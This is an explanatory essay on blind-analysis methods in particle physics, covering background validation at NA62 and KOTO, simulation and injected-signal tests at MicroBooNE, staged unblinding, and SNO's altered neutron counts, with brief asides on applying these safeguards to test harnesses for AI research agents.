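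The largest background comes from upstream, where kaons decay or beam particles hit material before the volume the physicists study. A pion from such an event can match an unrelated kaon by accident. In a true signal event, the kaon and pion tracks should pass within 4 millimetres of each other. The physicists dropped the usual kaon–pion matching cuts and counted 70 events that failed this distance requirement but otherwise resembled signal. They then extrapolated to smaller distances, much as they would from a sideband, using a factor of 0.19. After allowing for the probability that such an event would pass the matching cuts, they predicted 7.5 upstream events, with an uncertainty of about +2.9 and −2.2.

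The previous analysis, *Observation of the $K^+\to\pi^+\nu\bar\nu$ decay* (2024), assumed that the number of events did not depend on the distance below 12 millimetres, which gave a factor of 0.20 ± 0.03. The analysis of the new data instead fitted the shape, using samples rich in each of the two main causes, and the uncertainty grew to about 0.05. The wider uncertainty is more believable because it includes doubts about the shape that the older method largely left out.

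The total background prediction was 12.0 events. Before trusting it, the physicists compared predicted and observed counts in the regions around the signal regions, R1 and R2. The p-value was 0.65, meaning correct predictions would produce at least this much disagreement 65 percent of the time. Ten separate samples of upstream background gave a p-value of 0.79. *New measurement of $K^+\to\pi^+\nu\bar\nu$ branching ratio at the NA62 experiment* (Chang, 2026) shows the first comparison with the signal regions still blank.

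They then opened R1 and R2 and found 33 events. They had predicted 34.9, including 22.9 signal events if the Standard Model is right. Their fit divides the signal regions by the momentum of the pion:

| Pion momentum (GeV/c) | Predicted background | Predicted signal | Observed events |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15–20 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 20–25 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 25–30 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 30–35 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 10 |
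| 35–40 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 40–45 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4 |
| All | 12.0 | 22.9 | 33 |

The six background values add up to 12.3 rather than 12.0, a difference well within the uncertainty. The individual counts scatter as expected for such small numbers, and the fit describes them well. The fit gives a rate of 7.2 decays per hundred billion, with an uncertainty of about 2. Combining this result with data from 2016 to 2022 gives a rate of 9.6, also with an uncertainty of about 2. The combined rate agrees with the Standard Model. Martellotti (2026), in *New measurement of BR$(K^+\rightarrow\pi^+\nu\bar\nu)$ at the NA62 experiment*, expects the full data set to reduce the relative uncertainty from 20 to 15 percent.

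The result still depends on the background prediction. If the true upstream background were three events higher, the signal would shrink by about a seventh. The validation samples make a much larger error unlikely, at least for the mechanisms they include. The preliminary result that Chang reported used a background of 11.9 events, so the estimate changed by only 0.1 events after the physicists had seen the result.

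In the 2021–2022 analysis, the physicists noticed a surplus of high-momentum events in R2 compared with earlier data. They traced it to decays into a muon, a neutrino and a photon, in which the muon and photon hit the same spot in a calorimeter and together looked like a pion. The usual muon sample excluded these events because its selection required the calorimeters to identify a muon. The physicists built a new sample for this background and added a veto that reduced the background by a factor of 20 and removed 0.4 percent of the signal. About 0.8 such events remained in the prediction.

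Adding the veto was probably right, but the choice was not strictly blind, because a surplus in a signal region prompted it. It is convincing because the physicists could see the same decay clearly in other data and then checked their prediction on separate samples.

### KOTO's unexpected events

KOTO, an experiment at the J-PARC accelerator in Japan, looks for the decay of a neutral kaon into a neutral pion and two neutrinos. The Standard Model predicts that about 3 in every hundred billion neutral kaons decay this way. Such a decay should leave two photons from the pion in the detector and nothing else. The physicists use the photons to calculate where the kaon decayed and the pion's transverse momentum, which should be large because the neutrinos carry some momentum away. They hid the data in a region of these two variables slightly larger than the signal region, and chose their cuts using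 data outside it.

For the data from 2016 to 2018, *Rare strange particle decays* (2019) gives a preliminary estimate of 0.20 ± 0.16 background events, made shortly before the result came out. The physicists then opened the signal region and found four events. *Study of the $K_L\to\pi^0\nu\overline{\nu}$ Decay* (Ahn, Beckford and colleagues, 2020) reports that they later found a wrong setting in the timing used to reject events with extra activity. After they reprocessed the data with the same cuts, three events remained.

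In the final table, the backgrounds known before the result was opened add up to only 0.09 events. If that had been the whole background, three or more events would have appeared about once in 8,000 tries. The three events were also unlikely to be a signal, because they would have meant a decay rate about 70 times the Standard Model prediction and nearly three times an indirect limit from measurements of charged kaons.

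Ahn and colleagues then found two backgrounds they had missed. In the first, some neutral kaons hit the last collimator, a block that shapes the beam, and produced charged kaons. These could enter the detector because the magnet meant to sweep charged particles away was further upstream. There they sometimes decayed into a neutral pion, an electron and a neutrino, which looked just like the signal if the detector missed the electron. This source accounted for 0.87 ± 0.25 events. The other background, 0.26 ± 0.07 events, came from neutral kaons at the edge of the beam that decayed into two photons. Ahn and colleagues had assumed that every decay happened on the beam axis, so they overestimated the transverse momentum for these decays.

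With both sources included, the prediction rose to 1.22 ± 0.26 events, and the probability of seeing three became 13 percent. The physicists reported no signal and set an upper limit of 4.9 decays per billion.

KOTO did use control samples. For one of them, the physicists put an aluminium plate in the beam to scatter more neutrons into the detector, and trained a neural network to tell neutrons from photons. But that sample could only test their estimate of neutrons. The ordinary trigger also rejected events with a hit in the charged-particle counter in front of the calorimeter, so it discarded many of the decays that would have revealed charged kaons. To measure these kaons, the physicists had to take new data in 2020 with a trigger that required such a hit. From 847 suitable events, they estimated that there were 2.6 charged kaons for every 100,000 neutral ones. They also ran with the magnet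 off to let more charged kaons through, and observed 27 events in the signal region, against 26.0 ± 3.2 expected from simulation.

These measurements make the explanation credible because they don't rely on the three surprising events. The 13 percent is still not a blind result, though. The physicists searched hard for missing backgrounds because they had seen too many events, and they might not have searched as hard if the box had been empty. Ahn and colleagues deal with this fairly by marking in their table which sources they studied only after opening the box.

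Agreement in a control region therefore supports the prediction only for the backgrounds that the region contains. Chekanov similarly argues that a control region should have the same mixture of background processes as the signal region, and that otherwise checks made before opening cannot guarantee that the background is understood. Before opening the result, analysts should list the ways an event could imitate the signal and identify which open sample would contain each one. Any source without such a sample needs a special run, a simulation or a larger uncertainty. KOTO's published total of 1.22 background events also leaves out several sources for which the physicists had only upper limits, up to 0.10 events each. Leaving them out made little difference to that total, but it would have mattered for the original prediction of 0.09.

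For its 2021 data, KOTO added a thin detector in the beam to detect charged kaons, and new cuts that reduced the two-photon background by a factor of eight. Ahn, Farrington and colleagues (2024), in *Search for the $K_{L}\to\pi^{0}\nu\bar{\nu}$ Decay*, predicted 0.042 events from charged kaons, 0.045 from the beam's edge and 0.252 in total. They opened the signal region and found no events. This agrees with the prediction but is a weak test of it, because even a background of 1.22 events would have left the region empty about 30 percent of the time. The direct measurements of each background are better evidence that the prediction was right.

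## Developing the analysis on simulation and injected signals

Sidebands and control regions lie outside the signal region, so analysts cannot use them to measure how much true signal a cut would remove or to check whether the final fit works. They use simulation for this, where they can look inside the signal region as often as they like.

### How physicists make a simulated sample

Gombas, whose ATLAS search kept the neural network's scores closed, describes the usual steps. First, a program such as Madgraph draws random collisions from the probabilities that theory assigns to the possible outcomes. Each collision contains a few tens of particles, listed with their type, energy and momentum. A second program, Pythia or Herwig, simulates how the quarks and gluons radiate and turn into ordinary particles, and the list grows to thousands. A third, Geant4, simulates the passage of those particles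 through the detector and calculates the electronic signals they would leave. Reconstruction software then identifies electrons, muons and jets from these signals, as it does for real collisions. Simulated events come with a record of what happened, so the analyst can count exactly how many signal events each cut removes.

Some experiments replace part of this chain with real data. MicroBooNE, an 85-tonne liquid-argon detector at Fermilab near Chicago, stands close to the surface, and 20 to 30 cosmic rays cross it during every recording. The physicists simulate only the neutrino interaction and lay it over a real recording made while the neutrino beam was off (Abratenko, An and colleagues, 2021, *Search for an anomalous excess of charged-current quasi-elastic ν_e interactions*). The cosmic rays, the electrical noise and the dead wires (about a tenth of all the wires) are therefore real. Using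 these recordings does not reveal the result of the neutrino search, because they contain no neutrinos from the beam.

### When a simulation can reveal the outcome

A simulated sample depends only on the theory, the description of the detector and the choices of whoever made it. If none of these came from the closed data, the sample would look the same whether or not the real data contain a signal, so an analyst can study it for as long as they like without learning the outcome.

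Generators, the programs that simulate the collisions, pose a difficulty because they have adjustable parameters. *Monte Carlo tuning and generator validation* (2009) explains that generators rest on approximations and that physicists have to tune them, adjusting the parameters until the output describes experimental data. Tuning is harmless if the data come from somewhere else. MicroBooNE's physicists tuned their neutrino generator, GENIE, on measurements from T2K, an experiment in Japan, which contain no information about MicroBooNE's own closed events.

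Tuning on an experiment's own data is riskier. Shortly before the Large Hadron Collider started, *Systematic event generator tuning for the LHC* (2009) set out plans to tune generators on early data from the collider, and to work with ATLAS and CMS so that unpublished data could quickly improve the simulated backgrounds for new-particle searches. This plan was reasonably safe because the early data would consist mostly of ordinary strong-force collisions, but tuning on the full data set of a search would not have been. Suppose a closed window contains 200 background events and 30 signal events, and somebody fits the generator to the whole spectrum, including the window. If the generator is flexible enough, its new version predicts 230 events there. An analyst could then discover the surplus of 30 without opening the window, by comparing the old and new versions. If the analyst has only the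 new version, they will open the window, find the 230 events it predicts, and report no signal.

A real generator would probably absorb only part of the surplus, because most of its parameters control small details. But forcing the fit can make the generator describe other data less well. *QCD for Collider Physics* (2011) warns against forcing a model to describe data far outside its domain.

Later corrections to the simulation can carry the same information. Gombas found that the simulation of top-quark pairs failed for events with many jets, so he derived correction weights in the open control region and applied them in the signal regions too. The simulation predicted about 208,000 events in that control region. If the new particle had a mass of 1 TeV, it would have added about 90 events, or 0.04 percent, too few to distort the overall correction. But part of the correction depended on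 the network's score, and signal events collect at high scores, so their share there must be larger. The contamination is therefore worth calculating for each bin of a correction as well as for the whole region.

MicroBooNE's physicists corrected their simulated rate of neutral pions with their own data, but first removed the events that most resembled signal. The correction lowered one predicted background from 3.6 events to 2.8. Anyone who gives a research agent a simulator should know which data were used to set each parameter and correction, including those that somebody else fitted years earlier.

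### The Asimov data set

Before opening the signal region, analysts want to know how precise the result will be. They could simulate thousands of experiments, each with its own random fluctuations, and measure the spread of the results. Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics*, justify a shortcut that uses a single artificial data set in which every count equals its expected value. They call it the Asimov data set, after a story by Isaac Asimov in which one perfectly representative voter replaces the whole electorate. The count in bin $i$ is

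$$n_{i} = \mu' s_i + b_i$$

where $b_i$ is the expected background, $s_i$ is the signal that the theory predicts, and $\mu'$ is the signal strength that the analyst assumes, with 0 for no signal and 1 for the full predicted signal. The counts need not be whole numbers. Since nothing fluctuates, a fit to these pseudodata returns exactly the strength that the analyst assumed.

The expected uncertainty comes from asking how badly some other strength $\mu$ describes the same pseudodata. The likelihood $L(\mu)$ is the probability of the counts if the strength is $\mu$. The analyst calculates

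$$q_\mu = -2\ln\frac{L(\mu)}{L(\mu')}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{|\mu-\mu'|}{\sqrt{q_\mu}}$$

and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty to expect on the measured strength.

Take a search with one bin, 100 expected background events and 20 predicted signal events. If the analyst assumes no signal, the Asimov count is 100. The full signal would require 120, so

$$q_1 = 2\left[20 - 100\ln\frac{120}{100}\right] = 3.54, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3.54}} = 0.53$$

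The search should therefore measure the signal to within about half its predicted size. If there is no signal, it should typically exclude signal strengths above 0.87 (1.64 times 0.53) at 95 percent confidence. *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Projections for Beyond the Standard Model Physics* (2026) shows that when the two hypotheses differ little in every bin, $q$ can be quickly approximated by Pearson's chi-squared, the squared difference divided by the expected count. Here that is 400 divided by 120, or 3.3.

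None of this uses a count from the signal region, so the analyst can compare designs freely. For instance, if the control region determines the background only to within 10 events, the total uncertainty grows from about 10 events to 14, and $\sigma$ rises to about 0.7. The analyst can then no longer expect the search to exclude the predicted signal, and knows that a better background estimate is worth the work. The $b_i$ must come from simulation or open data. If somebody has fitted them to all the data, including the signal region, the pseudodata contain information about the outcome.

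Gombas fitted an Asimov data set before using the real scores. The fit returned a strength of zero, as it should, and showed that the top-quark correction would be the largest source of uncertainty, as it was in the real fit. The simulation predicted about 15,200 and 1,400 events in the two signal regions, but the real data contained 18,865 and 1,836. These differences were roughly as large as the stated uncertainties. Gombas reports some tension in the real fit and attributes it to poor modelling in those regions. The Asimov fit could not reveal this because its pseudodata agree with the model by construction.

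### Closure tests and injection tests

Analysts can also run closure tests on simulation. Because they know the true content of every simulated event, they can test the whole analysis, including the signal region. These tests catch programming errors, double counting and biased fits, but not errors in the simulation itself, because the same simulation supplies both the test data and the corrections the analysis applies to them.

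Test data are more demanding when they come from a different simulation than the one the analysis relies on. *Measurements of the electron neutrino-argon differential cross section without pions* (2026) describes how MicroBooNE's physicists used both kinds before unblinding. Their analysis includes unfolding, a calculation that uses the generator GENIE to remove the detector's blurring from a measured spectrum. They first unfolded GENIE's own prediction, then treated events from another generator, NuWro, as real data. For the proton energies, they also repeated the test with the total 15 percent lower, 15 percent higher, and scaled to match a third generator. Each time, the result was closer to the input spectrum than to GENIE's prediction.

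So the method does not simply return the model it started from. The criterion is still lenient, because a result that had moved only 60 percent of the way from GENIE to the truth would have met it.

An injection test adds artificial signal to a background sample and checks how much of it the analysis recovers. It can reveal signal losses that no test on pure background would show. In the earlier ABCD example, an injection test would have shown the analyst that the formula subtracts part of the signal. It is better to inject several amounts, including none, because an analysis that always reports ten events too many could easily pass a test with 400 injected events but would fail one with zero.

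Ideally someone outside the analysis chooses the amount of injected signal and keeps it secret. Otherwise the stopping bias that Klein and Roodman describe for real results can affect the test too.

### A secret signal in MicroBooNE's data

Some theories predict that a neutron inside an atomic nucleus can turn into an antineutron. The antineutron would annihilate with a neighbouring particle and produce three or four pions on average, leaving a star-shaped pattern in the detector. Abratenko, Alterkait and colleagues (2023), in *First application of a liquid argon time projection chamber*, searched for this pattern in MicroBooNE recordings made while the beam was off, when most of the activity is straight tracks from cosmic rays. They could develop the search on real recordings because earlier limits implied that even the recordings reserved for the final result should contain less than a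 millionth of a signal event.

For the injection test, they used a separate 5 percent of the recordings, containing 158,681 events. An unknown share of these had simulated signal added. The analysts applied their finished selection, and 268 events passed. They expected about 3 background events and knew from simulation that the selection keeps 70 percent of signal events, so the injected share $x$ follows directly:

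$$x \approx \frac{268 - 3}{0.70 \times 158{,}681} \approx 0.0024$$

This is 0.24 percent, or about 380 events. The experiment's own fit gave 0.23 ± 0.03 percent. The true share, which the analysts learned only afterwards, was 0.25 percent, or about 397 events.

The agreement is good, but the test checks some parts of the analysis much better than others. It would have exposed a selection that lost a third of the signal between the raw recordings and the final count. It is a weak check on the background because the injected signal was so large. With 10 background events instead of 3, the estimated share would still have been 0.23 percent, but an error of that size would have ruined a search that expected only 3.2 background events. A sample with no injected signal would have tested the background better. The final data were in effect such a sample, since the analysts found 2 events when they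 opened them.

The test also cannot show whether real annihilations look like simulated ones, because the 70 percent efficiency and the injected events came from the same simulation. The neural network was trained to separate simulated annihilations from real cosmic rays, so it may partly have learned to tell simulated charge from real charge. If so, the injected events would have passed for the same reason. The physicists examined this kind of error separately by changing the simulated detector response and the nuclear model, and assigned the efficiency an uncertainty of 8.6 percent.

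### Fake data before the electron-neutrino searches

MicroBooNE's main purpose was to follow up an anomaly from MiniBooNE, an earlier detector in the same beam. MiniBooNE had recorded more electron-like events at low energies than anyone could explain, an excess of 4.8 standard deviations. If electron neutrinos caused the excess, MicroBooNE should detect extra electron neutrinos too. Three groups of its physicists searched for them, each using different selection criteria. One selected events with an electron and a single proton. Another, described in *Search for an anomalous excess of charged-current ν_e interactions without pions* (2021), accepted any event with an electron and no pions. The third accepted every event with an electron, and *Search for an anomalous excess of inclusive charged-current ν_e interactions* (2021) reports that the group did not examine its candidates below 600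 MeV until the analysis was final.

Each group had to pass a series of tests on fake data before it could look at its real candidates. *Experimental and Phenomenological Investigations of the MiniBooNE Anomaly* (Kamp, 2023) describes five simulated data sets that looked like real data but contained alterations unknown to the analysts. One alteration was a large excess of electron neutrinos, and others changed the model of how neutrinos interact with nuclei. Each group ran its complete statistical analysis on all five sets, and every conclusion agreed with what the sets contained. The groups then opened the real signal data in stages.

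The sets with and without an excess show whether an analysis can find a signal and whether it reports one that isn't there. The sets with altered interactions are a harder test, because an analysis could mistake an error in the neutrino model for an excess. Because the alterations were secret, nobody could adjust a method to suit them. A harness could test a research agent the same way, with simulated data that vary in ways the agent does not know.

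Such tests cover only the signals that people inject. MicroBooNE's physicists built their artificial excess from MiniBooNE's spectrum, assuming that electron neutrinos had caused all of it. They set the artificial excess to zero below 200 MeV. MiniBooNE later reported an excess between 150 and 200 MeV as well, but the MicroBooNE analysis was already well under way and the physicists kept their model.

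The real data then differed from the simulation in a way that the artificial excess did not cover. The electron-and-proton search found 25 events where it expected 29.0, with too few at low energies. Without a signal, the physicists had expected to exclude an excess 0.98 times the size of MiniBooNE's at two standard deviations, but they excluded one 0.38 times the size. Kamp calculates that, without any excess, the data would differ from the prediction by at least this much only 1.4 percent of the time. Part of the mismatch came from a surplus between 800 and 900 MeV that looks like chance, but all three searches saw a deficit at low energies, and Kamp thinks it may be real. Comparing the expected and actual limits shows that much of the exclusion's strength comes from a deficit nobody has explained.

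### What simulation cannot show

A simulation contains only the processes that somebody put into it. No closure or injection test on KOTO's simulation would have revealed the charged kaons that its physicists had overlooked. Trying several generators helps only if at least one includes the missing process.

The real detector may also behave differently from the simulated one. Early studies for DUNE, a much larger liquid-argon experiment, suggested that neural networks could pick out neutron–antineutron events very well, but the 2023 MicroBooNE paper points out that those studies did not allow for errors in the simulated detector. That was one reason to try the method on real recordings. Cowan and colleagues note more generally that if no setting of a model's parameters matches reality, the result has a further uncertainty that their statistical method does not measure. Simulating more events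 does not reduce this uncertainty.

Physicists therefore check the simulation against real processes whose results they already know. MicroBooNE's physicists used neutral pions, which have a mass of 135 MeV, and electrons from muon decay, which have at most 52.8 MeV of energy. Both let them convert the recorded charge into energy, and for each the real and simulated values agreed to within 3 percent. These samples reveal faults in the detector model, and they are safe to release because neither known value depends on whether there is an excess of electron neutrinos.

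*Monte Carlo event generator validation and tuning for the LHC* (2009) says that published analyses must be virtually independent of a generator's modelling assumptions. Few can meet this standard completely, but real data can replace much of what an analysis would otherwise take from simulation. In the electron-and-proton search, physicists first predicted 27.4 events from simulation, with a systematic uncertainty of 3.8. They then counted muon neutrinos, which come from the same beam and interact with argon in nearly the same way, and used that count to correct the prediction to 29.0, with an uncertainty of 1.9. The correction still relied on simulation for the relation between muon and electron neutrinos, so it could have missed an error that affected only electrons.

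## Opening part of the real data before the rest

Only real data from the signal region are certain to contain any backgrounds that nobody has thought of, such as those KOTO's physicists overlooked. Many experiments therefore release some of these data before the analysis is final. They may open a random fraction of all events, or open the data in steps, starting far from the expected signal and moving toward it. They may also release the whole sample after secretly changing the number of events in it.

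### Random fractions

An open subsample is a small fraction of the real data, including the signal region, that analysts may study freely while they develop their methods. They then apply the finished analysis to the rest. In a bump search, a false peak created by tuning cuts on the open part should fade in the rest.

Klein and Roodman say that the events opened first must be chosen without bias, and that a random choice is safest. Physicists who opened only the data from periods with a high trigger rate would be studying unusual data. They also say that if events close together in time are related, physicists should pick whole blocks at random rather than single events.

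The open part must also have been recorded under the same conditions as the rest. Parts of a detector fail and beams change in intensity, so physicists have to sample more often than the conditions change. Finally, the open part must be large enough to show the backgrounds but small enough that tuning on it does not bias the full result.

Klein and Roodman admit that the last condition is almost never strictly true. If a tenth of the data contains no background events, the expected number in that tenth could still be as high as 2.3 at 90 percent confidence, or 23 in the full data. The two backgrounds that KOTO had missed totalled about 1.1 events, so an open tenth would have had only an 11 percent chance of containing one. Open subsamples expose common faults well but often miss rare backgrounds. Klein and Roodman advise opening the smallest sample that meets the first two conditions, then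 asking whether the remaining uncertainty about the background is acceptable.

Experiments have opened very different fractions of their data first. E888 at Brookhaven opened 10 percent of the data inside its signal region and hid the rest in a box. LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, also used 10 percent to tune a search for short bursts. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues opened 10 percent first in their work with AI agents. MiniBooNE opened only 0.5 percent of all its data, in addition to hiding a box. NOMAD, which looked for muon neutrinos turning into tau neutrinos, analysed its first run openly and then hid a signal box in a much larger second run. The first run held 20 percent of the data but was not a random sample, so anything that changed between the runs could have made it a poor guide to the second.

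### How much a fraction reveals

Let $\sigma$ be the statistical uncertainty of the result from the full data. A fraction $f$ of the data gives an estimate $x_{\text{open}}$ with the larger uncertainty $\sigma/\sqrt{f}$. The full result is a weighted average of this estimate and the one from the remaining data:

$$x_{\text{full}} = f\,x_{\text{open}} + (1-f)\,x_{\text{rest}}$$

The two parts fluctuate independently, so only the first term contributes to the covariance between the open estimate and the full result. That covariance is $f$ times $\sigma^2/f$, or $\sigma^2$. Dividing it by the two uncertainties gives the correlation:

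$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{(\sigma/\sqrt{f})\,\sigma} = \sqrt{f}$$

The result from an open tenth of the data therefore has a correlation of 0.32 with the final result, and the result from an open 30 percent has a correlation of 0.55. The open part determines only a fraction $f$ of the final result's random variation, because that share is the square of the correlation. For someone who knew the true effect, seeing a tenth of the data would narrow the range of likely final results by only 5 percent.

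In practice nobody knows the true effect, and the open part of the data also provides evidence about it. The number of signal events grows as $f$ and the background fluctuation as $\sqrt{f}$, so the significance also grows as $\sqrt{f}$. An effect that will reach 5 standard deviations in the full data typically reaches 1.6 in a tenth of the data. Background alone fluctuates up that far about once in 18 tries, so an excess of that size would be only a hint of an effect.

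| Fraction opened | Correlation with the full result | Typical size of a final 5-sigma effect in the open part | Increase in uncertainty if the open part is discarded |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 2.2 | 12% |
| 30% | 0.55 | 2.7 | 20% |
| 70% | 0.84 | 4.2 | 83% |

The rule describes marginal effects, but a large effect is visible in almost any subsample, and this matters when choosing what fraction of the data to open. If one training method will beat another by 30 standard deviations on a full set of test questions, it will lead by about 9.5 standard deviations on a tenth of them. A harness that released that tenth to a research agent would reveal which method wins.

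The rule also covers only random fluctuations. A calibration error shifts the open part and the rest together, which raises the correlation. If the systematic uncertainty is as large as the statistical uncertainty of the full result, an open tenth has a correlation of 0.43 with the full result rather than 0.32.

Klein and Roodman say that, used alone, an open subsample protects only against tuning cuts to fluctuations. The analyst still sees an early version of the answer and may stop looking for bugs when it seems right. The temptation is weaker than in a fully open analysis because the early version is so imprecise, but the imprecision also hides mistakes. A mistake that shifts the final result by two standard deviations shifts the result from a tenth of the data by only about 0.6 of its own, larger standard deviation.

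### Keeping or discarding the opened part

After opening the rest of the data, the analysts must decide whether to include the subsample in the final result. Klein and Roodman advise that if the subsample has to exceed about 30 percent of the data to measure the backgrounds, they should in principle discard it, since any bias from tuning would noticeably affect the answer.

The size of that effect follows from the weighted average. If tuning shifts the open estimate by $k$ of its own standard deviations, it shifts the full result by $k\sqrt{f}$ standard deviations. The ten-cut example produced a false signal of 3.1 standard deviations. The same degree of tuning would shift the full result by 1.7 standard deviations if 30 percent of the data were open, and by 1.0 if 10 percent were.

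A 30 percent threshold therefore looks generous. Few analysts would tune as hard as in the example, but discarding a tenth of the data removes this bias completely and increases the statistical uncertainty by only 5 percent. LIGO did discard its 10 percent. A search that expects no events loses somewhat more sensitivity, because its limit is inversely proportional to the amount of data kept. Discarding a tenth weakens the limit by 11 percent. Discarding 30 percent weakens it by 43 percent, so analysts have a strong incentive to keep the opened part just when it is most likely to cause bias.

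For its first publication, the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Canada opened the larger part of its data first, instead of the usual smaller part. Its physicists developed the analysis on 70 percent of the data and kept 30 percent in reserve. The result from the open part would have a correlation of 0.84 with the result from the full data, so the physicists could see most of the answer while they were still developing the analysis. The reserve could still expose a badly tuned analysis, though Klein and Roodman describe it only as a test for gross statistical bias.

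E787, an earlier Brookhaven search for the decay that NA62 measures, developed its background cuts on one third of the data outside its closed box and used the other two thirds to measure the background. Suppose that nine background events remain outside the box and the physicists invent cuts that remove all nine. If they then estimate the background from the same events, they will predict none, although similar events may survive inside the box. If they instead tune the cuts on three of the nine, they can test them fairly by counting how many of the other six survive. They then multiply that count by 1.5 to allow for the missing third.

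Analysts can tune a background estimate without ever seeing a signal event, so keeping the box closed does not stop them. Splitting the data addresses this problem, though it reduces precision somewhat.

### MicroBooNE's staged opening

MicroBooNE's physicists combined an open subsample with a series of steps toward the signal. In the search for events with an electron and a single proton, they expected any excess to lie at neutrino energies between 200 and 500 MeV. They also gave each event a classifier score from 0 to 1, and the final selection kept events above 0.95. Abratenko and colleagues and Kamp describe the order in which they opened the data:

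| Data opened | What had to happen first |
|---|---|
| A sample of about 7 percent, at all energies | Nothing; analysts had it early in development |
| Muon-neutrino events, electron candidates above 700 MeV, and events scoring below 0.7 | The collaboration reviewed the documented reconstruction and selection, which were then frozen |
| Electron candidates from 500 to 700 MeV, and events scoring 0.7 to 0.95 | The previous data agreed with the prediction, and the analysis passed its tests on simulated data |
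| The signal region, below 500 MeV and above 0.95 | The nearer data also agreed, the muon-neutrino correction was fixed, and the analysis passed a final review |

Each new stage also needed the approval of the whole collaboration. Kamp explains that the physicists chose this order because events with low scores or high energies were least sensitive to the excess. *Using Deep Learning Techniques to Search for the MiniBooNE Low Energy Excess* (2020) adds that most of the sensitivity came from below 400 MeV, so the data above 700 MeV could not reveal a significant excess. The physicists also released some histograms covering all energies, for variables they had chosen in advance as insensitive to an excess.

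The open sample revealed little about the outcome. The final prediction without an excess was 29 events, so 7 percent of the data should have contained about two. However, the sample did not test the detector across all three periods of data-taking. According to *Search for an anomalous excess of charged-current ν_e interactions without pions*, which used a similar sample, four fifths of the open sample came from the first period and one fifth from the third. The second period supplied 39 percent of the final data but none of the open sample. A random choice would have covered all three periods. The later stages did cover them, so a fault confined to the second period could still have been found before the signal region was opened.

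Too few simulated muon-neutrino background events passed the final cut of 0.95 to show how their energies were distributed. The physicists therefore fitted a curve to the simulated events that scored above 0.7 and scaled it down to the number expected above 0.95. They could test that curve on real events scoring between 0.7 and 0.95 without exposing the best signal candidates. Those events agreed with the prediction, with a p-value of 0.38.

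The stages nearest the signal could still reveal some of it. The energy measurement had a typical error of about 16 percent, so a neutrino of 450 MeV had roughly one chance in four of appearing above 500 MeV. A large excess would therefore have put some events in the 500 to 700 MeV sample. That was acceptable because the selection was already frozen, and nobody could adjust a cut in response. Opening the same events during development would have leaked information about the signal while the cuts could still be changed.

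The first energy range that the physicists opened contained the surplus between 800 and 900 MeV, which later contributed to the poor fit. If they had not already frozen the cuts, somebody might have found a reason to remove the surplus.

The search for events without pions also opened its data in stages, but with different boundaries. Its physicists first opened data with low classifier scores, then intermediate ones, and checked every variable that the classifier used. They also tested the selection on neutrinos from a second Fermilab beam, which reaches the detector at an angle and has about ten times the proportion of electron neutrinos that the first beam has. They predicted 53 events with protons and 16.9 without, and found 54 and 16. The check was useful because it used real electron neutrinos, but the search was not sensitive to a new signal in that beam.

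They then opened the high energies, followed by everything above 650 MeV. The combined p-value was 0.22, which they took as support for opening the rest. In the full data, they found 53 events with protons where they had predicted 78.9 ± 11.6, and more low-energy events without protons than expected. The combined p-value fell to 0.098, which is still acceptable agreement. But the drop shows that good agreement in the outer stages does not guarantee good agreement near the signal.

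A p-value of 0.22 was an easy case. If it had been 0.03, the physicists would have had to decide whether to stop, and by then they would have known which way the data disagreed. It is better to decide before each stage opens what the threshold for stopping is and what may change if the data fail to meet it. A harness could enforce both for a research agent by releasing the next file only after a fixed test has passed.

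### SNO's altered counts

SNO detected neutrinos from the Sun in 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, two kilometres underground. All types of neutrino were equally likely to split a heavy-hydrogen nucleus and release a neutron, so the number of neutrons gave the total neutrino flux. For the second phase, the physicists dissolved about two tonnes of salt in the water, because the chlorine in salt captures neutrons well and makes them easier to detect.

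The experimenters had already published a flux from the first phase and wanted the new measurement to be independent of it. A hidden box was unsuitable because they needed to study the neutrons themselves, so they released the data with the count altered.

Klein and Roodman explain how they added false signal. Cosmic-ray muons that cross the detector also release neutrons, so the physicists normally discard everything recorded in the 20 seconds after a muon. For the blind analysis, somebody cut a short gap in this veto, about 5 milliseconds after the muon, which is roughly when a neutron is typically captured. The gap let some of these neutrons into the data, in numbers comparable to the expected signal. The analysts did not know the gap's position or length, so they could not tell how many neutrons it had added. The neutrons made good false signal because they were real, and their measured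 energies closely matched those from a calibration source and from simulated solar neutrinos.

The physicists also removed an unknown share of all events. Klein and Roodman give the share as between 20 and 40 percent, while *Solving the Solar Neutrino Problem 2 km Underground* and *Recent Results from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* give it as less than 30 percent. Whether the range is wide enough to hide the answer matters more than its exact limits.

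Neither alteration is enough alone. Suppose the analysts count 1,500 neutrons and theory predicts 1,700. If they know that somebody added neutrons and removed none, the true number can't be above 1,500. They then know the result is below the prediction and may look for lost signal rather than extra background. If they know that somebody removed 20 to 40 percent of the neutrons and added none, the true number must be between 1,875 and 2,500. They then know the result is above the prediction and may look for extra background instead.

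With both alterations, the observed count is

$$N_{\text{observed}} = (1-r)(N_{\text{true}} + A)$$

where $A$ is the number added and $r$ is the fraction removed. If $A$ could be anything up to 1,000, the same 1,500 neutrons allow a true number between 875 and 2,500. The prediction of 1,700 lies well inside that range, and the analysts cannot tell which way the real result differs from it. Klein and Roodman say that the altered count then holds no information at all. That is slightly too strong, since the analysts could still rule out 3,000, but it is true for any value they were likely to expect.

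Removing events at random also fails to hide comparisons. SNO measured a second reaction, which only electron neutrinos can cause, and the ratio of the two fluxes showed whether neutrinos had changed type on the way from the Sun. Removing 30 percent of all events lowers both counts by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. The added neutrons did change the ratio. *The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* (2016) describes a third precaution that also changed it, in which the physicists' simulation code multiplied the probability of the neutron-producing reaction by an unknown factor. Random removal would have the same weakness in automated research, since deleting a random 30 percent of the test questions would not stop a research agent from seeing which of two methods scores higher.

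Once the physicists had fixed the analysis, they restored the removed events, took out the added neutrons and repeated the fits. The blind analysis gave a total flux of 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, with an uncertainty of about 0.4, compared with 5.09 in the first phase, with an uncertainty of about 0.6. The agreement is more convincing because nobody could have adjusted the second analysis to match the first result.

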